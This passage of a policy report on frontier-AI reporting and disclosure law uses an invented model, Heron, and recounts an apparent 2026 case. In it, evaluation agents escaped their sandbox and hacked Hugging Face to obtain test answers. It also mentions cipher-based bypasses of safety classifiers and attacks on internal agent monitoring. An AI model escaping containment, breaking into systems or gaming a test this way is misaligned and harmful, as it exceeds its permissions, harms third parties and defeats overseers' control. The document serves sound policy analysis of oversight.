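A capability trigger would require a full new evaluation if an update moved Heron's score on a set of benchmarks by more than a stated amount, markedly changed how often Heron refused harmful requests, or gave it a new dangerous ability. A drift trigger would require Larkfield to update its documentation if Heron's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts had shifted measurably while its name stayed the same. A component trigger would require a logged notice within a set time whenever Larkfield changed a part such as the system prompt, a filter or the tools it supplies, even if nobody had measured an effect.

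The alternative is to report at fixed intervals. Suppose Larkfield updates Heron every two weeks and reports every six months. It would make 13 updates between reports, and a dangerous change at a random point would go unreported for three months on average. Under the component trigger, an official would hear of the change within days, but would also receive at least 12 other notices, most of them trivial. A fixed interval would be easier for Larkfield to plan for and easier for officials to enforce, because anyone can see when a report is late.

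Larkfield has to run some tests on Heron to find out whether the capability trigger requires it to test Heron. It could run a cheap screening test on every update and save the expensive tests for updates that fail it. The mock hospital attack would be a poor screening test because Larkfield would need nearly 1,400 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 35%, and it made 20. Giving both versions a long set of questions is more practical, though answering questions is less like a real attack.

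Larkfield should also compare each update with the last version it fully evaluated. If it compared each update only with the previous one, six three-point gains would add up to 18 points without any of them exceeding a five-point threshold. Abraham and Bucknall offer their own thresholds only as illustrations. They warn that developers may learn to keep their scores steady on fixed tests while behaviour changes elsewhere, and suggest rotating the tests or giving trusted outsiders tests that the developer has not seen.

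None of the three triggers clearly covers the scanner. Customers attached it, so Larkfield had changed nothing, and Heron would have given the same answers to any fixed set of prompts. A trigger has to cover changes in how people use a model, as the EU Code's does, and somebody has to watch for those changes. A regular deadline also helps because it makes the developer check again even when it believes nothing has changed.

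The best rule therefore probably combines regular reports with reports triggered by significant changes. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report on models they use in-house after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They also discuss a proposal to match the length of each report to the change in risk. If little had changed, a quarterly report could mostly reaffirm the previous one.

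### Ninety-five real cases among 100,000 alarms

Developers also look for harmful use directly, usually with an automated monitor that flags suspicious conversations. Because harmful use is rare, the monitor's results are easy to misread. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with Heron in three months, and one in a million, or 100 in total, is a serious attempt to attack a network. Larkfield's monitor flags 95% of those attempts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other conversations.

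The monitor flags 95 of the 100 attempts, but it also flags about 100,000 conversations that are not attacks, so only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

Some legitimate requests will look just like attacks and set off false alarms. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in on its servers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company asked leading commercial models to analyse the intruder's commands, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face instead used an openly released model on its own computers.

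Larkfield could not honestly report 100,000 attacks. To report 95, it would have to read every flagged conversation, which would take about 5,000 hours at three minutes each, or nearly three years of one person's work. It will probably read a sample instead. If it reads 1,000 flagged conversations chosen at random, there is a 39% chance that it will find no real attempts, and it could then truthfully announce that its reviewers had confirmed none.

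A larger sample gives a usable estimate. If Larkfield reads 10,000 of the flagged conversations and confirms ten real attempts, it can estimate that about 100 of all the flagged conversations are real attempts, with a 95% interval from about 48 to 184. It should publish that range, because ten counts only the attempts found in the sample.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose Larkfield does read all the flagged conversations, and its reviewers recognise 90% of the real attempts and wrongly confirm only one false alarm in a thousand. They would confirm about 86 real attempts and 100 false ones. Larkfield would announce 186 attacks, and more than half would be errors, even though the reviewers were right more than 99% of the time. Having a second person check the 186 confirmed cases would remove most of these errors and take little extra work.

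The number of attempts the monitor missed is the hardest to establish. The five it missed are scattered among nearly 100 million unflagged conversations, so a random sample of a million would probably contain none of them. Larkfield can instead write its own harmful conversations and see how many the monitor catches. If it caught 190 of 200, the 95% interval for its detection rate would be 91% to 98%. Real attackers may hide their intentions better than Larkfield's staff do, or split a task among several accounts. If the monitor caught only half of real attempts, 95 detected cases would mean 190 attempts in total.

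A short public notice could cover all of this:

> From January to March, monitor version 3 scanned 100 million conversations with Heron and flagged 100,095. Reviewers read a random 10,000 of these and confirmed ten serious attempts to attack a network, from four accounts. A second reviewer checked all ten. We estimate that 48 to 184 of the flagged conversations were real attempts. The monitor caught 190 of 200 test conversations written by our staff, but it may miss a larger share of real attempts. It did not cover customers who use Heron through other companies' servers.

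If the estimate halves in Larkfield's next notice, the monitor's version number will help readers tell whether attacks became rarer or Larkfield made the monitor less sensitive. The number of accounts matters because ten attempts by one persistent person call for a different response from ten attempts by ten people.

### What monitoring costs users

In this example, Larkfield would expose about 100,000 harmless conversations to its reviewers in order to find 95 attempts. Stein and colleagues point out that people expect their use of AI to be private and may put personal information in their prompts. A flagged conversation might contain a patient's records or a company's list of unrepaired security flaws.

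A more accurate monitor protects privacy and saves work. Larkfield could run a second automated check on the flagged conversations. If that check kept 95% of the real attempts and only 1% of the false alarms, reviewers would read about 1,090 conversations, 90 of them real attempts, but five more attempts would be missed. The second check would also have to make different mistakes from the first, which would be hard to achieve if both learned from the same examples.

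Stein and colleagues also mention asking users to donate their conversations, and anonymising data before anyone analyses it. Researchers can learn a lot about ordinary use from donated conversations, but criminals are unlikely to donate theirs. Anonymous totals are enough for a public notice, but an investigator who needs to warn a hospital has to know which customer was involved.

A law could reflect this by setting different retention rules for different records. Larkfield could keep basic facts about all use, such as which tools were attached, and keep the text of a conversation for longer only if the monitor had flagged it. The basic facts would have been enough to reveal the scanner. An authority checking Larkfield's count would rarely need the conversations, since it could examine the method and run its own test cases through the monitor.

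### Models at work inside the company

A powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company and has no customers to monitor. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue aims its developer did not intend. METR argues that policies centred on testing before release treat AI like a car or a toy, where the main danger is to the buyer. METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before they use a model widely in-house.

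California requires large developers to summarise their assessments of these risks for the state, but the statute gives them little guidance on what to include. Charnock and colleagues try to provide that guidance for models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's own research and systems, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. They include publicly sold models because a released model can do as much damage inside a training system as an unreleased one.

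| | What developers should disclose | Main risk of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; share of the company's internal computing for running models that goes to them | Reveals research strategy; may push competitors to speed up |
| **Usage** | What tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews | Reveals how the company works; may attract criticism if there is little oversight |
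| **Safeguards** | How the company monitors and restricts the models; how hard it has tried to defeat its own controls; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get round the controls |
| **Governance** | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff report concerns; what the company does when a model behaves alarmingly | May expose weak procedures; may discourage the company from examining itself |

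Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks by publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted outside experts. This seems right for trade secrets and security, since a company can say that it monitors its models' actions without explaining what the monitoring would miss. The approach works less well for embarrassment, as they acknowledge, because a regulator may be just as alarmed as the public. A company that expects to have to report bad news has a reason not to look for it, the problem Polinsky and Shavell identified for product testing.

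If developers will not disclose everything in the table, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards apply to the internal models, which alarming behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. The last is especially useful because it is a number that officials can compare from year to year. If it fell from 90% to 40% in a year, they would know that people were losing track of how the next model was being built, even if every safeguard formally remained in place.

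Outsiders can find weaknesses a developer has missed. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. He discovered several new vulnerabilities, which he could not have found from a published summary.

The main weakness of Charnock and colleagues' proposal is that readers cannot check a report about a model that only the company can use. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because their reports create a written record that regulators can use against them later. But the record is a deterrent only if someone can eventually compare it with the facts. METR made such a comparison in its 2026 frontier risk report, which examined the strongest in-house models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues describe it as the first assessment of internal-use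 risk across several companies. California's law does not require developers to allow this, so any of the four could decline next time.

### A break-in that began as a test

The break-in at Hugging Face shows the harm AI systems can do before release. Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents entered part of the company's systems, copied credentials and reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. It could tell from more than 17,000 recorded actions that the attackers were AI agents, but it did not know whose they were.

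On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test of how well its models could hack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the company had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, got out of the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part.

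Hugging Face had stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face's monitoring worked better than OpenAI's, and OpenAI said afterwards that it needed stronger monitoring during internal tests.

The law probably did not require OpenAI to report this. California's was the only one of the three state laws that had taken effect. Since the attack caused no injuries or catastrophic damage, it could count as a critical safety incident only under the clause on models that deceive their developers.

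Arnold and Llerena examine that clause's conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every means available to finish the task. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a sandbox, so the exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" arguably does not apply, although KQED reads it as exempting the incident. The hardest condition to meet is increased catastrophic risk, because the attack injured nobody and fell far short of a disaster. In August, a senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would probably not have covered it either.

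Other duties come closer to covering the attack. California's periodic summary of internal-use risks might have mentioned it, but only if OpenAI had included it in an assessment, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page confirms that developers submit these summaries confidentially. The EU Code is a closer match because it counts a serious cybersecurity breach as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, though it is less clear how the Code applies to an internal test involving an unreleased model. California also requires companies that have been hacked to disclose data breaches, as KQED notes, but it has no similar rule for a company whose model did the hacking.

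OpenAI has since proposed a change that would cover an attack like this one. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The passage Engadget quotes covers monitoring but not reporting, so legislators would need to add a reporting duty. They might also want to include escapes that harm no outside company. KQED reports that OpenAI had disclosed one such case the day before, in which an unreleased model left its sandbox and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

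Nobody outside the companies knows how common such events are. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI over the attack in November, called it one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. KQED points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers to have disclosed such failures, though others may have had them too.

Arnold and Llerena object that the present definition makes a developer settle difficult questions about deception and risk before it has to report, when the report is meant to help answer them. They would require brief reports of a much wider range of events and longer reports only for serious ones. They would also want to know how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took and whether there had been earlier warnings.

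A workable rule could use facts that an engineer can establish within hours. A developer would have to send a short notice if its model entered a system the developer had no permission to use, or left the environment meant to contain it. This would apply whether the model was in training, under test or on sale. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report once it connected the attack to its tests, without first deciding whether its agents had meant to deceive anyone. The rule would also need to make developers keep and check logs of their tests, since they could not report an escape they had not noticed.

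## Choosing who receives the findings

A report helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, found that its model Heron took over a mock hospital network in 14 of 20 attempts when it had a commercial scanner and ran without safeguards. Hospitals could use that finding to fix their networks, and a regulator could use it to question Larkfield's safeguards, but criminals could use it to choose a model for an attack. Anyone drafting a reporting duty therefore has to decide who receives the findings and in what order.

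### What each recipient can do

The times in this table are rough judgements for a serious hacking ability in a model already on sale.

| Recipient | What it can do with the finding | How soon it needs it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulator** | Question the developer, demand changes, seek a fine | Days to weeks | Lacks technical skill; grows too close to the companies |
| **Technical institute** | Repeat the test; check other models for the same ability | Days | Has no power to make anyone act |
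| **Emergency or security agency** | Warn likely targets and organise repairs | Hours to days | Drowns in reports; keeps the ability for its own attacks |
| **Other developers** | Test their own models and tighten safeguards | Days | Copy the ability or leak it |
| **Defenders, such as software makers and hospitals** | Repair flaws, disconnect equipment | As soon as there is something they can do | Are too numerous to keep a secret |
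| **Business customers** | Switch off a risky tool or feature | Hours, if their product is exposed | One of them may be the attacker |
| **Foreign governments** | Protect their own networks | About when domestic defenders do | Use the finding for espionage |
| **The public** | Press for action; check the developer's claims | After repairs, or at once if attacks have begun | Attackers read the news too |

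Kolt and colleagues want any government body that receives findings to be able to keep them secret, understand them, respond with adequate resources and legal authority, and act impartially. A regulator usually has the authority but may lack the expertise. Technical institutes such as Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could repeat Larkfield's test, but few can order a company to do anything. However, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that companies may have fewer concerns about reporting to a body that is not a regulator.

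A security agency can warn hospitals faster than either, but its staff may have colleagues who want to use Heron against an adversary. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a government could credibly signal to other countries that it will not turn a capability into a weapon. Such a signal is hard to make credible when the capability is software that leaves no visible trace in an arsenal.

Other developers need the finding because their models may have the same problem. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) gives the example of a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that works on similar systems at several companies before any of them has finished its internal review. Competitors also learn from a warning what is possible, so it should contain little more than they need to check their own models.

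Who can defend against a danger depends on what the danger is. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a cloud company can refuse to host a model. Thousands of hospitals could not keep Heron's ability secret, but they could disconnect a vulnerable device without knowing why. The contractor that sells Heron with a scanner is worth telling early because it could switch the scanner off the same afternoon, even though it cannot judge Larkfield's evidence.

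A hospital in Dublin may run the same software as one in Boston, so some foreign governments need a warning too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a government could inform trusted intelligence partners, individual countries, or international groups that work against the spread of weapons. A later section covers the duties that states owe one another.

### Defenders before the public

O'Brien and colleagues adapted their design from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a practice in cybersecurity. Somebody who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. The paper, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, applies the idea to "dual-use" capabilities, which can serve both attack and defence. A finding would move through these steps:

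1. A finder, such as a developer, a hired evaluator or an independent researcher, reports the capability to a government clearing house called the coordinator.
2. The coordinator checks what kind of danger it is and how serious it looks, collecting only the information it needs for that.
3. It passes the report to a lead agency for that danger, which convenes a working group of defenders.
4. The group verifies the finding and responds, for example by repairing software or asking the developer to restrict access.
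5. The public learns of the capability once defenders have had time to act.

The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible. This works only if attackers do not yet know the capability exists, or know but cannot get a model that has it. In the paper's cyber scenario, which meets both conditions, a developer discovers partway through training that a model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The report reaches the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which confirms it and alerts the National Security Council. Agencies then use the model to find flaws and get them repaired. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

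A released model is a harder case, because any customer might already have found the capability. Biology may be harder still, because a model that can design a pathogen does not necessarily help anyone make a vaccine, whereas a tool that finds software flaws also helps to repair them. O'Brien and colleagues accept that some capabilities have no defensive use. A three-month head start is also much less useful if the defence takes years to develop.

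Under this design, all reports go to one coordinator, which passes them to specialist agencies. A researcher who discovers something alarming does not have to work out which agency to call, and developers deal with one form and one set of rules. However, no American agency is clearly responsible for some dangers, such as a model that copies itself to other computers. The coordinator would have to handle those reports until it found a more suitable agency.

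O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the office would need about 15 full-time staff and $8 million a year to process between 100 and 1,000 reports. Even with 1,000 reports, each person would handle only one or two a week. They expected most reports to come from five to ten companies. A vague legal definition could make the estimate too low, because companies afraid of punishment for staying silent would report everything. Among other remedies, they suggested giving reliable reporters an electronic signature that moves their reports up the queue.

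Finders also have reasons not to report. A company may fear leaks of its trade secrets. A researcher who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets may have broken the law by receiving them, and someone who wants to confirm that a model can explain how to make an illegal drug might have to make the drug. The paper calls for legal protection for people who report, which seems essential if the system is to receive reports from anyone outside the large developers.

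Mehta adapts the design to models used inside companies and adds that each working group would prepare its response in advance, including steps such as cutting a system off from the network. Each group would also be independent of the developer whose report it was handling. Technical staff from the companies could take part, except in their own employer's cases.

### Different information for different recipients

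The clearing house controls the order in which people learn of a finding. Kolt and colleagues' *Responsible Reporting* instead proposes choosing the recipients of each part of a report by its content. Only governments would receive information about how a developer builds and deploys its models. Governments, participating developers and selected independent experts would receive information about risks, harms and safeguards.

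In Heron's case, Larkfield would tell the government which data and hardware it used for training, and where its data centres are. Rival developers and experts would not see any of that, but they would see the results of the hospital test, the evidence that Heron can exploit software flaws, and a description of Larkfield's safeguards. Some categories of information overlap. The results of a general test of a model's biological skill go only to governments, while those of a test of biological risk go to all three groups, but a single evaluation could easily be both.

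This arrangement limits commercial secrets to the fewest people but lets more people learn dangerous information. Kolt and colleagues reduce that risk by requiring strong information security from the experts and by allowing a developer to tell only some government bodies about a dangerous capability. But they don't specify when a developer should report, or whether its competitors should be told at the same time as officials. O'Brien and colleagues partly answer these questions with their sequence.

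Under a reciprocity rule, developers would have to contribute information to receive any. This gives each company a reason to join and stops others from benefiting without contributing. But it could also leave a company that refuses to take part unaware that its model shares Heron's ability, and the hospitals that suffered the attack would have had no say in that refusal. Reciprocity makes sense for routine safety research, but an urgent warning should go to every developer that needs it, including those that don't contribute.

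Kolt and colleagues also consider ways to make participation less costly:

- Competitors could receive some reports without the developer's name, although anyone who had seen Larkfield's mock hospital would guess whose report it was.
- Companies could pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually as they took part in good faith.
- The law could protect developers from liability arising from what they report.

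The last of these matters most if the report goes to a body that can also punish the developer. The protection should probably cover the act of reporting and leave the developer liable for the harm itself. Otherwise Larkfield could escape responsibility for an attack by being the first to report it.

### One finding on days 1, 7 and 90

Suppose that Heron has been on sale for a month when Larkfield discovers that Heron can find a serious class of flaw in remote-management software, one that lets an intruder log in without a password. In tests on 40 widely used products, Heron finds 12 such flaws, some in hospital equipment. The case is invented, and the days are illustrative, not deadlines from any law.

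On day 1, Larkfield sends the coordinator a report giving the version of Heron, the kind of flaw, the test conditions and an estimate of how many customers could already do the same. The coordinator forwards it to CISA the same day. Larkfield also tells each of the 12 software makers about the flaw in its own product only, and restricts this use of Heron to customers it has checked. Ordinary customers are not told, though a few may notice that Heron has started refusing certain requests.

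By day 7, government testers have reproduced the result. The coordinator sends other developers a test to run on their own models, but not the prompts that made Heron succeed. Two of them find that their models have the same ability, so restricting Heron will not be enough. CISA, without mentioning AI, tells hospitals and allied governments which products to take off the internet until a repair is ready. Larkfield lets the software makers use Heron under supervision to look for related flaws.

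By day 90, 11 of the 12 makers have issued repairs and most hospitals have installed them. Larkfield and the coordinator now tell the public that models can find this class of flaw, but withhold the details of the twelfth maker's unrepaired flaw. The next section covers how much else to withhold.

If the rules required only public reports, Larkfield might not have to publish anything on day 1, day 7 or day 90. Heron is neither new nor substantially modified, so Larkfield could hold the finding until the next model's transparency report. Meanwhile, the 12 makers might not know that their products were vulnerable.

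Under a stricter law requiring immediate publication, attackers would learn of the ability on the same day as the makers. If an attacker needs 10 days to exploit such a flaw, and makers and hospitals together need 50 days to repair it, hospitals would be exposed for 40 days. With coordinated disclosure, the repairs would be finished before publication, and hospitals would be exposed only if an attacker had found the flaws independently.

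That exception is serious because Heron had already been on sale for a month. If an attack began on day 20, the coordinator should warn the public then, not on day 90. Openly released weights would also call for a faster timetable, since Larkfield could not restrict copies people had already downloaded.

Setting a date for public disclosure in advance also puts pressure on software makers and agencies to act. If they expect the finding to remain secret, a software maker can keep postponing its repair and an agency can keep postponing its response.

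Little of this would be compulsory today. The discovery would probably not count as a critical safety incident under the three state laws. Under the EU Code, Larkfield might have to send the AI Office an updated Model Report, but sending it would not by itself get a warning to the 12 makers.

### What the laws took from the two designs

The state laws share the simpler features of both designs. California, New York and Illinois each name an office to receive reports and set a deadline for submitting them. New York and Illinois give companies 72 hours, the same period as a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure that O'Brien and colleagues had pointed to. In California and New York, members of the public can also report incidents. According to BillTrack50's summary, New York's amendments exempt certain reports from public disclosure to protect trade secrets and national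 security.

The laws mostly leave out what happens after a developer files a report. In the text published by the New York State Senate, New York's office "may" send incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk to other government bodies, but the clause sets no deadline. An agency that could protect hospitals might therefore receive this information late or not at all. The laws do not give other developers a reciprocal right to receive safety information, and they require urgent reports when an incident occurs, not when a developer discovers a dangerous capability.

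A capability found during internal use can reach the states through the periodic risk summaries, but slowly. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says that current guidance requires developers to send these summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter. A developer that assessed a new danger on 2 January could send the summary on 30 April and still be on time.

### Three offices with different strengths

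California chose the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which favours quick warnings, although the deadline for reporting most incidents is 15 days. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page offers a secure portal where developers and the public can confidentially report incidents, and developers can submit their internal-use summaries. The page belongs to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is well suited to reports about hacking, but a report about a pathogen or a deceptive model would need other expertise.

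New York created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. The office got its first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, about three months before the law takes effect. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that he is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* adds that existing department staff, some with expertise in AI and cybersecurity, were already working on the law and that more full-time staff would follow.

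Money looks like less of a problem. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, says that the state budget provides $10.4 million to carry out the act, but that the state had not announced the office's final size. The $10.4 million is more than the $8 million a year O'Brien and colleagues proposed for their clearing house, and both sums cover staff and technology. DIGIT can get technical help from a new research centre at Binghamton University. The Paypers reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital, and that it will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review safety frameworks.

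The act also requires large developers to pay assessments. DIGIT's parent, the New York Department of Financial Services, is already funded entirely by charges on those it regulates, including more than 3,000 financial institutions, according to its testimony to the legislature. There are far fewer frontier developers, so each could matter more to DIGIT's budget. Because the payments are compulsory, developers are more likely to capture DIGIT through their expertise, if it comes to depend on the same few companies to explain what their reports mean.

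New York partly separates the office that receives reports from the one that seeks the largest penalties. DIGIT receives the reports, while the attorney general, who announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, can sue for civil penalties. This may make developers more candid with DIGIT, but only slightly, because DIGIT can pass their reports to other authorities.

The EU AI Office receives the fullest information of the three. Signatories of the Code send it their safety frameworks, Model Reports and updates, so it can learn that a model is dangerous before anything goes wrong. It also supervises them, and the Commission can fine them far more than any American state can. These powers give the office the strongest means of making developers respond, but also give developers the most reason to word their reports to it carefully.

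The US federal government has the agencies best placed to organise a defence, but it has no equivalent channel. Mehta notes that neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department bureau that ran reporting under the Biden order has a mandate to collect AI incident reports. The White House's AI Action Plan calls for a centre to share intelligence about AI threats across critical infrastructure. ML Strategies (2026) says the centre would link CAISI with the Office of the National Cyber Director. For cyberattacks, such a centre could do much of the clearing house's work if developers sent it capability findings and it passed them to the companies whose software needed repair.

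## Deciding what is published and what is withheld

In the last section's example, Larkfield was ready by day 90 to tell the public that Heron could find flaws that let an intruder log in without a password, but one of the 12 software makers had not yet released its fix. If Larkfield published only that claim, nobody could check it or tell how serious the capability was, but publishing everything would give attackers the unfixed flaw and the prompts used to find it.

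The case for publishing more is that outsiders can check the developer's work, customers can choose better and other companies can learn from the results. Publication also puts pressure on the developer, partly because, as Charnock and colleagues note, companies want to look at least as responsible as their competitors. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) adds that openness can increase public trust and so encourage people to adopt AI.

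However, published details can help attackers, reveal trade secrets, or spoil a test if later models train on its questions. They can also spur rivals to catch up. In SB 53, the California Legislature lists competition among the benefits of transparency, but Charnock and colleagues worry that if a company reveals a big shift of computing power to its in-house models, others will speed up. Both may be right, because companies can compete on safeguards as well as on capability.

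### From a verdict to a working prompt

The least revealing thing Larkfield could publish is a threshold verdict, such as "Heron exceeded our threshold for finding software flaws". Outsiders can use it to ask whether Larkfield took the steps it promised in its safety framework, and an attacker learns only that Heron might be worth trying. Bowen and colleagues propose that public reports include at least this kind of result, and that developers give the detailed methods to government bodies when security concerns rule out full publication. But readers can't tell from the verdict alone whether Heron barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it.

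With a score, such as flaws in 12 of 40 products, a hospital can compare Heron with last year's version, and researchers can see a skill growing before it reaches the threshold. Criminals can also use the score to choose a model, though they can test models themselves once they are on sale. Rivals learn more from the score of an unreleased model, because it shows them what is possible. Anthropic still disclosed a large jump in the cyber skills of its Mythos model before releasing it. Larkfield should normally publish its scores.

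Readers can judge from a test question how hard the test was and whether it resembles a real attack. Publishing the whole test would ruin it for later use, but publishing a few questions does little harm. If Larkfield published 5 of its 500 questions about software flaws and the next model memorised them, the score would rise by at most one percentage point. Larkfield could then replace those five. For biological weapons, even one answer may be dangerous, so the developer might need to publish an equally difficult question on a harmless subject instead.

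Larkfield should usually withhold a successful prompt, because an attacker can copy it. Researchers need the exact wording to reproduce a result, but Larkfield can share it privately with evaluators and other developers. Repairing Heron would not make the prompt immediately safe to publish, since the prompt might still work on another company's model.

A list of failed safeguards is the hardest case, because customers have a strong claim to know that a safeguard failed, but an attacker gains a great deal from learning which one. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the automated filters that screen requests and answers. The testers found several ways past the filters, including disguising requests in cipher, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. Larkfield could publish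 the number and seriousness of its failures at once, then add the details after the repair.

For each item, Larkfield should ask whether attackers could easily get the information elsewhere. The state laws already apply this idea to models, because their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information available in much the same form from other sources. Larkfield should also ask whether it can fix the weakness the item reveals. If it can, it needs to withhold the item only temporarily.

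### Format and timing

The drafter first has to decide whether developers must publish full documents or summaries. The state laws require them to publish the whole framework but only summaries of the risk assessments. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators dropped requirements to disclose testing when they narrowed the earlier bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed.

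Developers have a lot of freedom in deciding what a "summary" includes. Larkfield must explain the redaction if it blacks out a score, but if it writes a summary that leaves out the score, it has arguably redacted nothing and doesn't have to explain the omission. A law that requires summaries should therefore list what each one must contain, starting with the threshold, the score and the test conditions.

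A fixed template makes omissions visible and companies easier to compare. Free text lets a developer explain an odd result that doesn't fit the template. The European Commission offers a standard form for the technical documentation that Article 53 of the AI Act requires, but developers can publish it in part or not at all, as Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh note in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2026). Illinois requires machine-readable summaries but does not prescribe their fields, so two developers could comply with files that nobody can compare. A short compulsory table followed by free text would probably work best. The table should accept "not tested" as an answer if the developer gives a reason.

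Timing should depend on what the developer is publishing. Ordinary test results could come out two weeks before a release, which would give a hospital contractor time to point out that Larkfield had forgotten the scanner. The state laws allow publication on the day of release. They allow even more time for safety frameworks, since a large developer has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and justify it. It could apparently weaken a commitment, release a model under the weaker version and explain the change weeks later.

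Developers should delay publishing details that could help an attacker, but only up to a fixed deadline. Larkfield could promise to publish them when the repair is ready or after 60 days, whichever comes first.

### Who decides on redactions

California's SB 53, the New York RAISE amendments in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Illinois's SB 315 have nearly identical rules on redaction. All three let the developer decide what to redact without an official's prior approval. By contrast, the EU Code limits what developers must publish in the first place. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

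| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the developer publishes** | Framework; summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, plus the outside audit report and a summary of it; framework and audits from 2028 | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk |
| **What it may remove** | What it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | Same | Same | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
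| **Must it explain?** | Yes, as far as the reason for the redaction allows | Same | Same | No specific rule |
| **Who has the full text** | The developer, for five years | Same | Same, but auditors can see it | The developer and the AI Office |

The EU arrangement gives officials more information and the public less. Kyrychenko and colleagues note that the AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the developer confirming it. This access does not seem to make publication unnecessary under the condition, though a signatory might argue that the AI Office can assess the risk by itself. Officials in Brussels may know less about hospital networks than the people who run them, and those people can point out a missing test only if they know which tests the developer ran.

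Under the American rules, the developer has to keep the unredacted text for five years, but officials have no routine right to read it. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have given New York's homeland security division and attorney general access to unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended act keeps the five-year requirement but drops that access. An attorney general could presumably demand the full text in an investigation, but would first need some reason to suspect the redactions.

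Illinois goes further by letting the outside auditor see everything, although the developer can require the auditor to read it on the premises without taking notes. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law that contains the redaction rule, so it could report that a redaction was unnecessary. State officials get only a redacted copy of the audit report. Yet the same law exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to hold some.

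It would be better to let developers make their own redactions and publish on time than to have officials approve every redaction first. Prior approval would require officials to have a lot of expertise and might delay reports that customers need. Within a few weeks of publication, someone with the full text, such as a regulator, an auditor or an evaluator embedded in the company, would check the redactions and order the developer to restore anything it had no good reason to remove.

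A developer's reason for a redaction should be specific enough to challenge. Readers learn almost nothing from "Redacted for public safety", but if the developer writes "We removed the names of the products because one still has an unrepaired flaw", they can ask when the repair is due. The state laws favour the longer note because they require a developer to describe the "character and justification" of a redaction, though only as far as the concern behind it permits.

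### One finding in two versions

Larkfield's entry for the login flaws might look like this on day 90. The confidential version goes to the government clearing house and its technical experts. All the details are invented.

| | Public entry | Confidential version | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
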